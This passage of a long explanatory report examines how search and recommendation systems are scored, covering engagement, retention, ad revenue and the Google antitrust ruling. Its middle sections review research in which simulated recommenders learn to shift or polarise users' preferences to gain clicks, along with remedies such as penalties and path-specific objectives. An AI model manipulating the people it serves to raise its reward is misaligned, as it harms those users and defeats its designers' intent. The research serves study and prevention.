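1 − *ρ*(*x* − *c*)² − (1 − *ρ*)(*ω* − *c*)²

where *c* is the page's content, *x* is the user's taste and *ω* is the truth, which is either 0 or 1. The weight *ρ* measures how much the query is a matter of taste. It is high for "best jeans for me" and low for "capital of Nebraska". Users don't know the truth, so they spend more time on a page when they expect to enjoy it more. The engine learns by trial and error. It begins by showing random pages and increasingly shows whatever held people with the same browsing history for longest.

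In simulations, the engine did very well on pure shopping queries and settled facts. It did worse on contested questions, such as whether red wine is good for your health. When the web contained only weak evidence about the truth, about 23% of users ended up leaning towards the wrong answer, even on queries where taste didn't matter. Only 0.07% would have done so if the engine had kept showing random pages. Random pages are a fair sample of the evidence, though they would be little use to someone buying jeans. A personalised page is weaker evidence. Sensible users will discount it if they suspect the engine chose it to please them, so mistakes take longer to correct.

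Users do even worse in the version of the model where they don't realise how much the engine personalises. Their beliefs become extreme, and they spend more time on the pages than is socially optimal. Someone who is sure that only tablets help their headaches might linger on pages that agree, as others with the same history did, and take each new page as more proof.

These results come from simulated users, and Germano and Lovo presented them as preliminary. Their model also assumes that time spent always rises with expected enjoyment, so it leaves out cases like the confusing tutorial, where a clear answer would have shortened the visit. Including such cases would probably make time spent look like an even worse objective.

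Germano and colleagues (2025) model a social media platform that ranks items by clicks plus some multiple of likes and shares. People with extreme views are quicker to like and share items that match their views, so giving likes and shares more weight increases engagement but also moves extreme items up the ranking, where they crowd out more accurate ones. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on likes and shares, which would give platforms a reason to reduce that weight. Ordinary web results don't have likes, so the model applies mainly to feeds, where the field evidence is mixed.

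A company that can't measure how much its users benefit has alternatives to maximising engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) models a recommender that learns people's tastes from their choices. In this model, optimising engagement signals can leave users much worse off, but a policy that starts with a mix of popular and niche items serves them much better, without measuring how much they benefit. If the company is patient enough, this policy comes close to the best possible result for both users and engagement. The popular items keep people engaged while the niche ones help the system discover what each person would value.

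### Do people come back because they benefit?

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that people return to feeds that use it. According to Cunningham, the leaders of social media companies care most about long-run retention (whether people keep using the service), and rank by engagement because it improves retention. In experiments, feeds ranked by engagement typically have 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run than unranked ones. The aim of retaining users also gives companies a reason to correct the worst effects of ranking by clicks. When YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising viewing time in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention eventually rose. Facebook found that showing fewer posts with exaggerated or incomplete headlines usually made people more likely to keep coming back.

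The model of impulsive and reflective selves partly supports this argument. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so a visit is better evidence of benefit than another click during the visit. But a visit only shows that the person expects some benefit, not how much. In the table, users visit both for ordinary content that gives them a benefit of 10 and for very moreish content that gives them a benefit of 1.

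Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at both how many people visit and how long they stay. With the ordinary content in the table, people visit if their time is worth less than 3 per item. With the very moreish content, that limit drops to about 1.07, so people whose time is worth more than that stop visiting, while those who remain stay longer. Fewer visitors combined with longer visits is therefore a warning sign. A company could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend. In the model, it can infer how moreish the content is from the extra time they spent. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, however.

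To switch, people also need a better alternative and a way to know that it is better. Mehta found that Google has a monopoly, so its users have few alternatives, and someone who never sees the most helpful page can't know that they are missing it. Cunningham adds that platforms often lose users when they cut back on "sensitive" content, such as abuse and hyper-partisan politics. It is hard to say what this means for users' interests, because many users express fairly positive views of such content when platforms ask them.

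People may also return to a search engine because they still have the problem. Satisfied users may come back with other questions, which Bing's engineers were counting on. But a person who read that their painkillers were causing their headaches, and managed to stop taking them, might never need to search for headaches again. Someone who had read the tumour page could be back the next day, and their return would count as a success when measured by sessions per user.

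## Could a ranking system learn to change its users?

A search engine's users can change along with its results. After a week of reading about tumours, the person with headaches may start searching for rarer diseases and click on alarming pages more readily, which would make them easier to predict. A system scored on clicks can therefore raise its score either by getting better at finding what people want or by changing people so that they want what it can easily supply.

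Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second effect in the title of their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The distribution is the mix of users and choices that a system encounters, and a shift is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. If a crash-prediction program is trained in summer, snow will cause a shift, but not an auto-induced one. A program that warns drivers of a collision does cause a shift, because they brake and the crash never happens. These shifts aren't always bad, since preventing crashes is the program's purpose. A recommendation system can cause two kinds of shift. It can change who uses the service, for instance by driving away people whose tastes are hard to predict, or it can change what a particular person likes.

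### An example with 20 showings

Suppose a feed shows someone 20 items, one at a time, and can offer either varied items or sensational ones. The user clicks on half of the varied items and, at first, 40% of the sensational ones. After five sensational items, the user develops a taste for them and clicks on 80% from then on.

varied: 20 × 0.5 = 10 clicks

sensational: 5 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.8 = 14 clicks

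A one-step learner chooses whatever is most likely to get a click right now, so it shows varied items every time. A long-horizon learner maximises total clicks, so it makes five poor showings to get fifteen good ones. Its engineers set clicks as its only objective, and changing the user turned out to be a good way to get them.

Many systems fall between these two. Reinforcement learning usually includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for every step the learner waits. With a factor of 0.9, the sensational items are worth about 5.4 discounted clicks and the varied ones 4.4. With a factor of 0.75, the varied items are worth slightly more, 1.99 compared with 1.97.

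A one-step learner isn't completely safe either. If it occasionally shows a sensational item as a trial, the fifth trial will change the user's taste. The higher click rate will then cause the learner to switch to sensational items.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the change is bad for the user. Someone who slowly learned to enjoy opera could produce the same 14 clicks. The answer depends on whether the user would endorse the new taste on reflection, and the system has no record of that.

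### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate when they say a system "has an incentive" to do something. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to show sensational items is present for both learners, but it is not revealed to the one-step learner. A long-horizon learner with too little data might also fail to pursue it.

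Hiding an incentive can be a useful safety measure, but a company may depend on it without knowing, and then reveal the incentive by changing how it trains the system. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests to see when this happens.

In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. Guessing zero for both gives the lowest expected penalty in any single round. However, if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, that guess removes an expected penalty of 1 from the next round. A program that does this has made its task easier instead of making better predictions.

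The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the program half a point in the current round and loses it a full point in the next. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the program should maximize only its current-round score and defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the program is giving up points now to gain more later.

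Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though the rewards hadn't changed. A learner that happened to cooperate improved its own later rounds, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

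Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every round, so a longer view wasn't the only cause. A program with no outer loop also failed. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each choice from past rewards, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers gave it a particular starting point. A program that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, and it attributes the higher reward to its current move. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

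Krueger and colleagues' remedy was context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has moved on before the benefit arrives, so another learner gets it. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with only ten learners. It also kept the Q-learning program from cooperating most of the time in any run.

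### A simulated news recommender

The researchers next simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty learners each had their own copy of the audience and tried to predict which article a user would click. Users changed in two ways. Seeing an article always made them more interested in its topic, a rule the researchers based on evidence that people find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Users who liked what they saw also visited more often.

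The audience changed even without an outer loop. Adding one made the learners accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

More accurate systems might change people more, so the researchers also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners with an outer loop caused more change than those without one when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%. Only fairly capable learners seem able to benefit from changing the audience.

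Context swapping didn't help this time. In the simple tests, every copy of the environment stayed much the same, but here the audiences grew different from one another, so a good recommendation for one could be a poor one for another.

### Tracing a path through the user

Engineers can look for this kind of incentive before they train a system. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to work out what a system could benefit from observing or controlling. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for any other relevant factor, and arrows show what affects what. If a path runs from a decision through a circle to a reward, the system may have an incentive to control that factor.

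For a recommendation system, two such paths are:

recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → user's later interests → later click → reward

Designers want the system to use the first path. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call use of the second path "user tampering". They use two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why the diagram needs a separate circle for interests. Both students click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob has friends in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Leaving interests out of the diagram would also leave out the path that runs through those interests.

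The path alone doesn't prove that tampering will happen, since changing the user must also increase the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' interests. The definition is clear, but nobody can train a real recommender in such a world.

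A ranking system could learn to change its users in a simulation where a Q-learning program recommended 30 political articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. There were five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule on field studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

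With left-wing users, the program spent most of the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when the users had become more likely to click on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they liked, since nothing could polarise them in this simulation. It used the same strategy with users it had not encountered in training.

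A much simpler system got similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. The Q-learning program could have got about as much reward without a strategy of provoking users, yet it learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A company that saw only the total number of clicks would have had little reason to notice which kind of system it was running.

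### Estimating the change before launch

If a company wants to avoid changing its users for the worse, it needs some way to predict what a new system will do to them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning this from old records:

1. Collect what earlier systems showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's current preferences from that history and predict their next choice.
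3. Let the new system make recommendations to this simulated person, add their predicted choices to the history, and repeat.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with ones that seem safe.

The last step is the hardest, because people's tastes change constantly, and often for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues use two rough standards: the preferences the person started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random, which approximates having no recommender. They then train the system on the sum of three scores: how much people engage with its choices, how much they would have liked those choices with their original preferences, and how much they would have liked them with the preferences that random items produce.

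In the 20-showing example, someone who had kept their original taste would have clicked on 8 sensational items. If random items don't change tastes, the sensational feed scores 14 + 8 + 8 = 30 and the varied feed scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With a slightly heavier penalty, the varied feed would score higher.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with these results:

| System | Engagement | Judged by original preferences | Judged by preferences under random items |
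|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but mostly from people whose preferences it had changed. Before the change, those people would have found its choices worthless. The one-step system pushed people in the same direction, though less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system largely solved the problem but reduced its engagement by about 30%, a large loss for a company that approves changes for gains of a fraction of a percent. The loss was about 14% when the researchers trained the systems on a model learned from records, as a real company would have to do.

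The method also assumes an accurate model of how preferences lead to choices. If someone clicks on the tumour page out of fear and the model counts the click as a preference for tumour pages, its estimate of which changes are safe will be wrong.

### Taking the benefit away

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something delicate if it is easy to harm on purpose and its ideal state is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system on only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part, so they don't have to specify which beliefs are good.

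They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point by going the long way round and 10 by taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. A standard robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot evaluates every plan as though the person will stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot will take the short way, and the objective gives it no reason to rescue them.

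With this approach, the system would score the feed's sensational items as if the user's taste never changed. They would get 20 × 0.4 = 8 clicks, so the system would choose the varied items, which would get 10. But if the user developed a taste for sensational items from talking to friends, the system could start showing those items.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of this in Krueger's news simulation. The outer loop compared the learners using scores calculated as if users' interests had stayed fixed, or had developed without the learner's influence. All three versions slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the change at first but eventually increased it by making the learners more accurate.

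Interests still changed, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations had some effect. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if what the system does for other reasons is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of someone whose existing beliefs mean that the content they find most interesting would also radicalise them. A system could show them that content simply because it is interesting.

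The method is also difficult to use outside a simulation. Engineers would need to observe or estimate people's interests and know how those interests would have developed otherwise. Ordinary experiments generally can't measure an effect along only one path over several steps. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but let the system build loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to earn repeat visits through good service. A search company might favor that choice because it benefits from repeat visits.

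### Did the researchers build in the result?

In all of these simulations, recommendations change people's tastes because the researchers wrote that effect into the rules. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift is there "by construction". Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more predictable when users held certain preferences, so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate them. Kasirzadeh and Evans' program could hardly have learned to polarise people if opposing articles had no effect on them.

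The simulations are still evidence about how the learning systems behave. When Krueger and colleagues changed only the training method, keeping the users and the reward the same, the users' interests moved further. They didn't write that difference into the simulation. The program also learned the three-stage strategy on its own. The experiments support the claim that if recommendations change people, and the changed people click more, then systems trained with some common methods will learn this without being programmed to.

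They provide no evidence that either condition holds for real people, or of how strong the effects might be. In the feed example, if the taste for sensational items rose to only 50%, those items would get 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 clicks, so even the long-horizon learner would choose the varied ones. Real users also talk to friends, get bored and read other websites. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

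### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Companies have started to use reinforcement learning in recommendation systems, mostly with short horizons. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a Q-learning system with a one-step system in a live test on 40 million users of a video platform. Users of the Q-learning system watched 15.8% more videos for at least ten seconds and saved 3.7% more. The system ignored anything that happened after the session ended. Its discount factor was 0.75, so a save ten videos later counted for less than 6% of an immediate one. With that factor, it would have chosen the varied items in the feed example by a small margin.

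The system also had no chance to learn that it could reshape users' interests. The engineers trained it on simulated users whose reactions came from the company's existing prediction model. Those users could react to the last few videos, but the general description of their interests stayed fixed. The engineers found no change in the diversity of the system's recommendations. They also wrote that reinforcement learning was still rare in very large recommendation systems.

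*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a longer-term example, a system on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that tries to build lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. In a test on 20% of users in late 2024, the system raised average watch time by 0.13% and weekly retention by 0.02%. These increases could mean that viewers found creators they really like or that they formed a habit.

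The simulations showed narrowing, but some evidence suggests that a ranking system may also benefit from broadening its users' tastes. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a month-long test of a reinforcement learning system for news that increased both clicks and the variety of articles people read. At Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, engineers reward the home feed for getting people to engage with things unlike their past interests, because they think new interests keep people coming back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%.

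### Does this apply to search?

Web search gives a system less opportunity to change its users, because people arrive with a question and the system usually scores each query separately. A search engine can find the capital of Nebraska without changing anyone's tastes. Google's rater score also gives the system little incentive to change users, because the score uses a fixed set of queries and a ranking change can't improve it by altering what ordinary users search for next.

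Clicks offer less protection. If people who have read about tumours start clicking on more alarming pages, Navboost may rank those pages higher without any planning. The ranking would be adapting to people it had helped to change, as the one-step learner did after its fifth trial.

A ranking system could learn to plan if a company scores each result by what happens afterwards. For example, the first page someone reads about headaches affects what they search for next. A system scored on the whole session could learn to show first the page that leads to the most further searches it can satisfy, even if another page would have answered the person's question. Krueger and colleagues name search results, news feeds and automated suggestions as places where such incentives could cause problems.

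Pinterest's search ranker used to predict only immediate engagement. Pinterest now also credits it for what users do later in the session, such as saving or downloading images. In a live test, the share of searches that led to a significant action, such as a click or a save, rose by 0.25%. This is the closest case to the simulations in a deployed search system, though the ranker learns from records of past sessions and doesn't use reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The result also fits the simplest explanation, that the new rankings are better.

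Suggested queries appear before the user has asked for anything, so they have more room to influence what people want. The Chinese shopping site Taobao shows suggested searches on its homepage. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model that writes them, which is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based largely on how likely the user is to click. In a 30-day test, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.3%, and the share of people who returned within a week rose by 3.7%.

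The model is rewarded only for the immediate click, not for creating a taste that leads to clicks next month. But Taobao retrains both the click predictor and the model every day on users' latest behaviour. If today's suggestions get someone interested in camping equipment, tomorrow's can build on that interest.

### Could A/B tests act as the outer loop?

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the learners were short-sighted, and the problem began when an outer loop kept the ones with the best scores. A company does something similar when it runs an A/B test and releases the winner. This comparison is an inference, since the outer loop in the experiments was a computer program and the researchers didn't study company testing.

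Suppose a company tests two feeds, neither of which plans ahead, and one happens to favour sensational items. After five showings per user, the varied feed leads by 2.5 clicks to 2. After seven, the sensational feed leads by 3.6 to 3.5. If the company stops the test early, it will choose the varied feed, but if it waits, it will choose the one that changed people's tastes. This complicates the case for long tests. They give unhappy users time to leave, which was why Bing's engineers cared about return visits, but they also give a feed time to gain clicks from the tastes it has changed.

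Companies do run such tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, that measured how often people came back to images they had saved. Pinterest also adjusts how much weight its rankings give to later behaviour. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest explain that a separate program searches for the best weights, and that engineers choose ones that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. This process is an outer loop that selects for return visits, but their results measure only what people did, so they can't establish whether the selected weights worked by changing anyone's preferences.

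The outer loop can also catch mistakes. When Pinterest began to penalise images that people opened and closed within a second, the overall metrics for its home feed improved. Longer measurement then showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often, so the engineers changed the penalty for those users.

A/B testing may also have some built-in protection. If a company randomly reassigns its users for each new test, both versions start with people whom earlier versions have influenced. A version's results include any benefit from changing its own users during the test, but competing versions share any later benefit, much as in context swapping. The protection is weaker when a test lasts months, and context swapping failed in the simulation most like a real news service.

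A company could check directly for lasting changes by showing both groups the same unpersonalised results for a few weeks after a test. If people who had used the sensational feed still clicked on more sensational items than the others did, the difference would have to come from the people themselves, because both groups would be choosing from the same results.

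## Does the need to earn money pull results away from users' interests?

Most people search the web for free because advertisers pay for it, so a search engine can gain from results that suit advertisers better than users. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, were still doctoral students when they introduced the search engine in a 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

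When Sergey Brin and Larry Page searched for "cellular phone" in their Google prototype, the first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. In a 1998 paper, they wrote that a search engine selling phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also reported that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that query, which it wouldn't have needed if the search had worked. They argued that better results reduce the number of ads people need to find what they want, although some advertisers will always pay to win customers from a rival or to announce something new.

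The airline's homepage could have been hidden by an ordinary fault that nobody hurried to fix because it was profitable. The bug that raised Bing's revenue shows that profitable faults do occur by accident.

Brin and Page doubted that users would punish mild bias, since even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. The search company OpenText reportedly sold the top places in its results, which caused an uproar, and it didn't last as a search engine. But Brin and Page thought a company that quietly ranked its friends' pages slightly higher might avoid such a reaction. They wanted a transparent search engine run by academics. Google, the company they founded, started selling search ads in 2000.

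### When a detour pays

Supermarkets put milk and bread at the back so that customers walk past everything else. Economists call this search diversion, and *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2011) works out when it is profitable. In the paper's basic model, an intermediary guides people to two stores. Each person would get a benefit *H* from their favourite store and a smaller benefit *L* from the other, but only the intermediary knows which is which. Every visit takes some effort, *c*. The intermediary sends a share *q* of people to their favourite first and the rest to the other store first.

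People whose effort is below *L* visit both stores anyway. The others stop once they have found their favourite, so with chance *q* they make one visit and gain *H*, and otherwise they make two visits and gain *H* + *L*. They use the service only if their effort per visit is no more than the average gain per visit:

*c* ≤ (*H* + (1 − *q*)*L*) / (2 − *q*)

Lowering *q* brings extra visits but drives away the people who find searching most tiresome. In an invented example, 100 people have efforts spread evenly between 0 and 1, *H* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.2. The intermediary earns 1 cent when someone visits their favourite store and 3 cents when they visit the other store.

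| | Favourite always first (*q* = 1) | Random order (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the service | 80 | 60 |
| Visits to favourite stores | 80 | 60 |
| Visits to other stores | 20 | 40 |
| Revenue | 140 cents | 180 cents |

A quarter of the users leave, but revenue still rises by 29%. If both kinds of visit paid 1 cent, revenue would be 100 cents with or without diversion. So when effort is spread evenly like this, diversion raises revenue only if the intermediary earns less from the store people want than from the one they don't want.

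That is often the situation in web search, where the search engine earns nothing from organic results. The person with daily headaches might get the most help from a free page by a public health service, while a clinic pays the search engine for each click on its ad. The detour is milder than in the model, because an ad doesn't force anyone to visit the clinic first. Still, Hagiu and Jullien point out in a 2009 draft that Google's eleventh organic result is on a second page that most people never open, while ads that may be less relevant appear on the first.

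Diversion can also lower prices. A store that gets more visitors who don't especially like it has to charge less to sell to them, which partly makes up for shoppers' wasted effort. In a follow-up, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms that charge their users have less incentive to divert them than free platforms do, because a platform that charges loses the fee when a user leaves.

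All of this assumes that people know how reliable the recommendations are. According to a footnote in the 2009 draft, if they don't, the intermediary could lower *q* without losing anyone, so good recommendations wouldn't last. Brin and Page's remark about experts is important here because the threat of leaving does little to protect a search engine's quality if people can't judge it.

Product recommendations can directly reflect the company's interests. Hagiu and Jullien mention that Netflix's recommender used stock levels and suggested another film when the best match was unavailable. That seems harmless and probably saved people some disappointment. But *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) gives conditions under which a monopolist making personalised recommendations will recommend purchases that reduce welfare.

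### Does owning a site bias the results?

A search engine can have a reason to favour some sites even if none of them pay it. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) models a search engine that sends each person to one of two sites and competes with both for advertisers. An advertiser can reach someone on the results page or on the site they visit next. If that site is full of ads, an ad on the results page is worth less. The search engine can therefore raise the price of its own ads by sending people to the site that shows fewer ads.

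Users agree with this up to a point, because they dislike ads too. In the simplest version, the share of people who should go to site 1 for the users' benefit is

*x* = 1/2 + (*d*₂*a*₂ − *d*₁*a*₁) / 2*t*

where *a* is the number of ads on each site, *d* is how much each ad annoys people and *t* is how much they mind a poor match. Suppose *t* is 1, each ad costs a reader 0.05, site 1 has two ads and site 2 has six. Then 60% of people should go to site 1. If the search engine sends 70% there to protect its ad prices, the extra 10% end up on a site that suits them less well, even allowing for the ads.

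A search engine's financial stake in a site can help users as well as hurt them. A search engine that takes a share of a site's ad revenue has a reason to send people there, but it also earns more from each searcher, which gives it more reason to attract searchers with good results. If people are quick to leave a poor search engine, its bias toward the site can shrink. A search engine that owns the site outright will also show fewer ads on it to keep ad prices up, which makes the site more pleasant to visit. The overall effect on users can go either way, which is one reason the self-preferencing cases against Google have been so hard to settle.

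In a later paper, *A model of biased intermediation* (2019), de Cornière and Taylor argue that whether bias helps or harms users depends on how the favoured firm earns its money. Bias can help users if the firm earns more by offering them a better deal, as a free health site might if useful pages bring it more income per reader. It harms them if the firm earns more at their expense, as a shop does by raising its prices.

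Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) describe how a monopoly search engine could worsen its organic results to make ads on other websites less effective, so that merchants would be willing to pay more for search ads. It could also give relevance too little weight in its ad auctions to earn more from merchants with high profit margins.

These are theories about incentives, and there is less evidence about what companies do. *Design of Search Engine Services* (Edelman and Lai, 2016) does show that page layout can move many people towards paid results. It compares similar travel searches for which Google showed different pages. When Google placed its own Flight Search service prominently, clicks on ads rose by more than half, and clicks on organic results fell by about the same number. Click data don't show whether the travellers got worse flights.

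### How people learn to ignore ads

Search companies can measure the revenue from a change to their ads within hours. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad titles by adding the first line of the text below them. The idea waited in a queue for more than six months before a developer tried it. Revenue then rose so fast that it set off an alarm meant for billing errors. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, the change raised Bing's revenue by 12%, or over $100 million a year in the US alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

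The longer titles' effect on revenue was clear within a few hours, but sessions per user, one of the measures Bing weighs against revenue, is much less sensitive. A rule of releasing any change that raises revenue without statistically significant harm can therefore let small harms through. The longer titles might have helped people understand what they were clicking on, or they might have made ads look more like results.

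The effects on users also take time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied ads blindness, which is what they call it when people learn to ignore ads, and its opposite, ads sightedness. They worked on Google's search ads, and they needed to separate what people had learned from the immediate effect of seeing different ads. A companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explains how they did it:

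1. Before the test, show two groups the same ads, to check that the groups behave alike.
2. For about three months, show one group the usual ads and the other the new arrangement.
3. Show both groups the same ads again and see whether their clicking still differs.

Suppose the new arrangement is more ads. If, during the last stage, the people who had seen more ads click on 2.55 of every 100 ads and the others click on 3, then the first group's habit of clicking on ads has weakened by 15%.

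The drawback is having to wait until the end, so Google also picked a new random group each day, showed it the new arrangement for that day only, and compared it with the group that had seen it from the start. Both groups saw the same kind of ads, but only the long-running group had had time to get used to them. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click gradually moved to a new level and stayed there.

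The quality of the ads people had already seen explained the drift. People clicked more later if they had seen relevant ads that led to good pages, and less if they had seen poor ones. A 2022 blog post, also called *Focus on the Long-term*, explains that adding ads usually lowers their average quality because the search engine has to go further down its list of candidates. The groups were made up of browser cookies rather than people, so the results might have reflected a quirk of cookies that survive for months. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely, since it would be strange for ad quality to predict such a quirk.

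The amount that people learn can decide whether more ads are profitable. Say that more ads raise revenue by 10% at once, and that revenue then moves in line with clicks per ad:

clicks per ad later fall by 15%: 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, so revenue ends 6.5% lower

clicks per ad later fall by 3%: 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067, so revenue ends 6.7% higher

The two effects cancel out when the fall is about 9%. A company that looked only at the first week would add the ads in both cases.

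Google found strong effects of this kind on phones and cut the number of ads there by about 50% over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business. In 2011 it had already changed its auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking on an ad. This is probably the best evidence that the need to earn money can work in users' favour, but it depends heavily on someone measuring the long-term effects. Each study took months, and the short-term results had been misleading. LinkedIn has also run long tests on the ads in its feed, and *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) still describes revenue and engagement as "often conflicting objectives".

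Ads blindness protects people only from ads they can recognise as bad. Someone with a headache might click on an ad for painkillers, buy a packet and feel better an hour later. That good experience makes them more likely to click on the next ad, even if the tablets keep bringing the headaches back.

### What worse results cost Google

When organic results get worse, a search engine loses money only if people search less or go elsewhere. The ruling against Google by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) cites a 2020 Google experiment that estimated this loss. A one-point fall in IS, the rater score, went with a 0.66% to 0.99% decline in search revenue. Nayak estimated that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower IS by half as much.

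The court took this to mean that a significant loss of quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". It treated the result as evidence of monopoly power, along with Google's admission that it changes its product without worrying that users might leave. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, quotes the court's view that only a monopolist could do this.

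Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who has worked on search ranking for over 18 years and set up the experiments, objected in a series of posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. He said that the numbers are big, that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse, and that the court had turned experiments meant to improve the product into evidence that Google had no reason to improve it. Nobody had actually removed Wikipedia, and that comparison was only meant to convey the scale.

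Moulton's statistical objection is the most important. The estimate compares two noisy measurements, and noise in a measure of quality makes quality appear to matter less than it does. Suppose each real point of quality is worth 2% of revenue, but half the variation in the measured score is noise. A simple comparison would then give only 1%. Nayak, too, had defended the rater score only as an aggregate measure. Losses can also take time to appear, as they did when Microsoft deliberately tested worse results.

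The court and Moulton may both be right, because they were answering different questions. For a company with $100 billion a year in search revenue, a loss of 0.66% to 0.99% is $660 million to $990 million, which a team could rightly be proud of preventing. But a change to the ads can be worth far more, as Bing's longer titles were. If a new layout brought in 3% more revenue but lowered quality by a point, revenue would still rise by about 2%. Google has a reason to keep its results good, but by this estimate a moderately profitable change could outweigh it.

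Google says the people who rank results never trade users' interests for revenue. Moulton described a strict "firewall" between search and ads that keeps search engineers from seeing revenue figures, and said he never learned how the experiments affected ad revenue. The firewall keeps money out of the ranking objective as long as managers respect it, but it came under strain during a revenue emergency in 2019. It also doesn't determine how many ads appear above the results.

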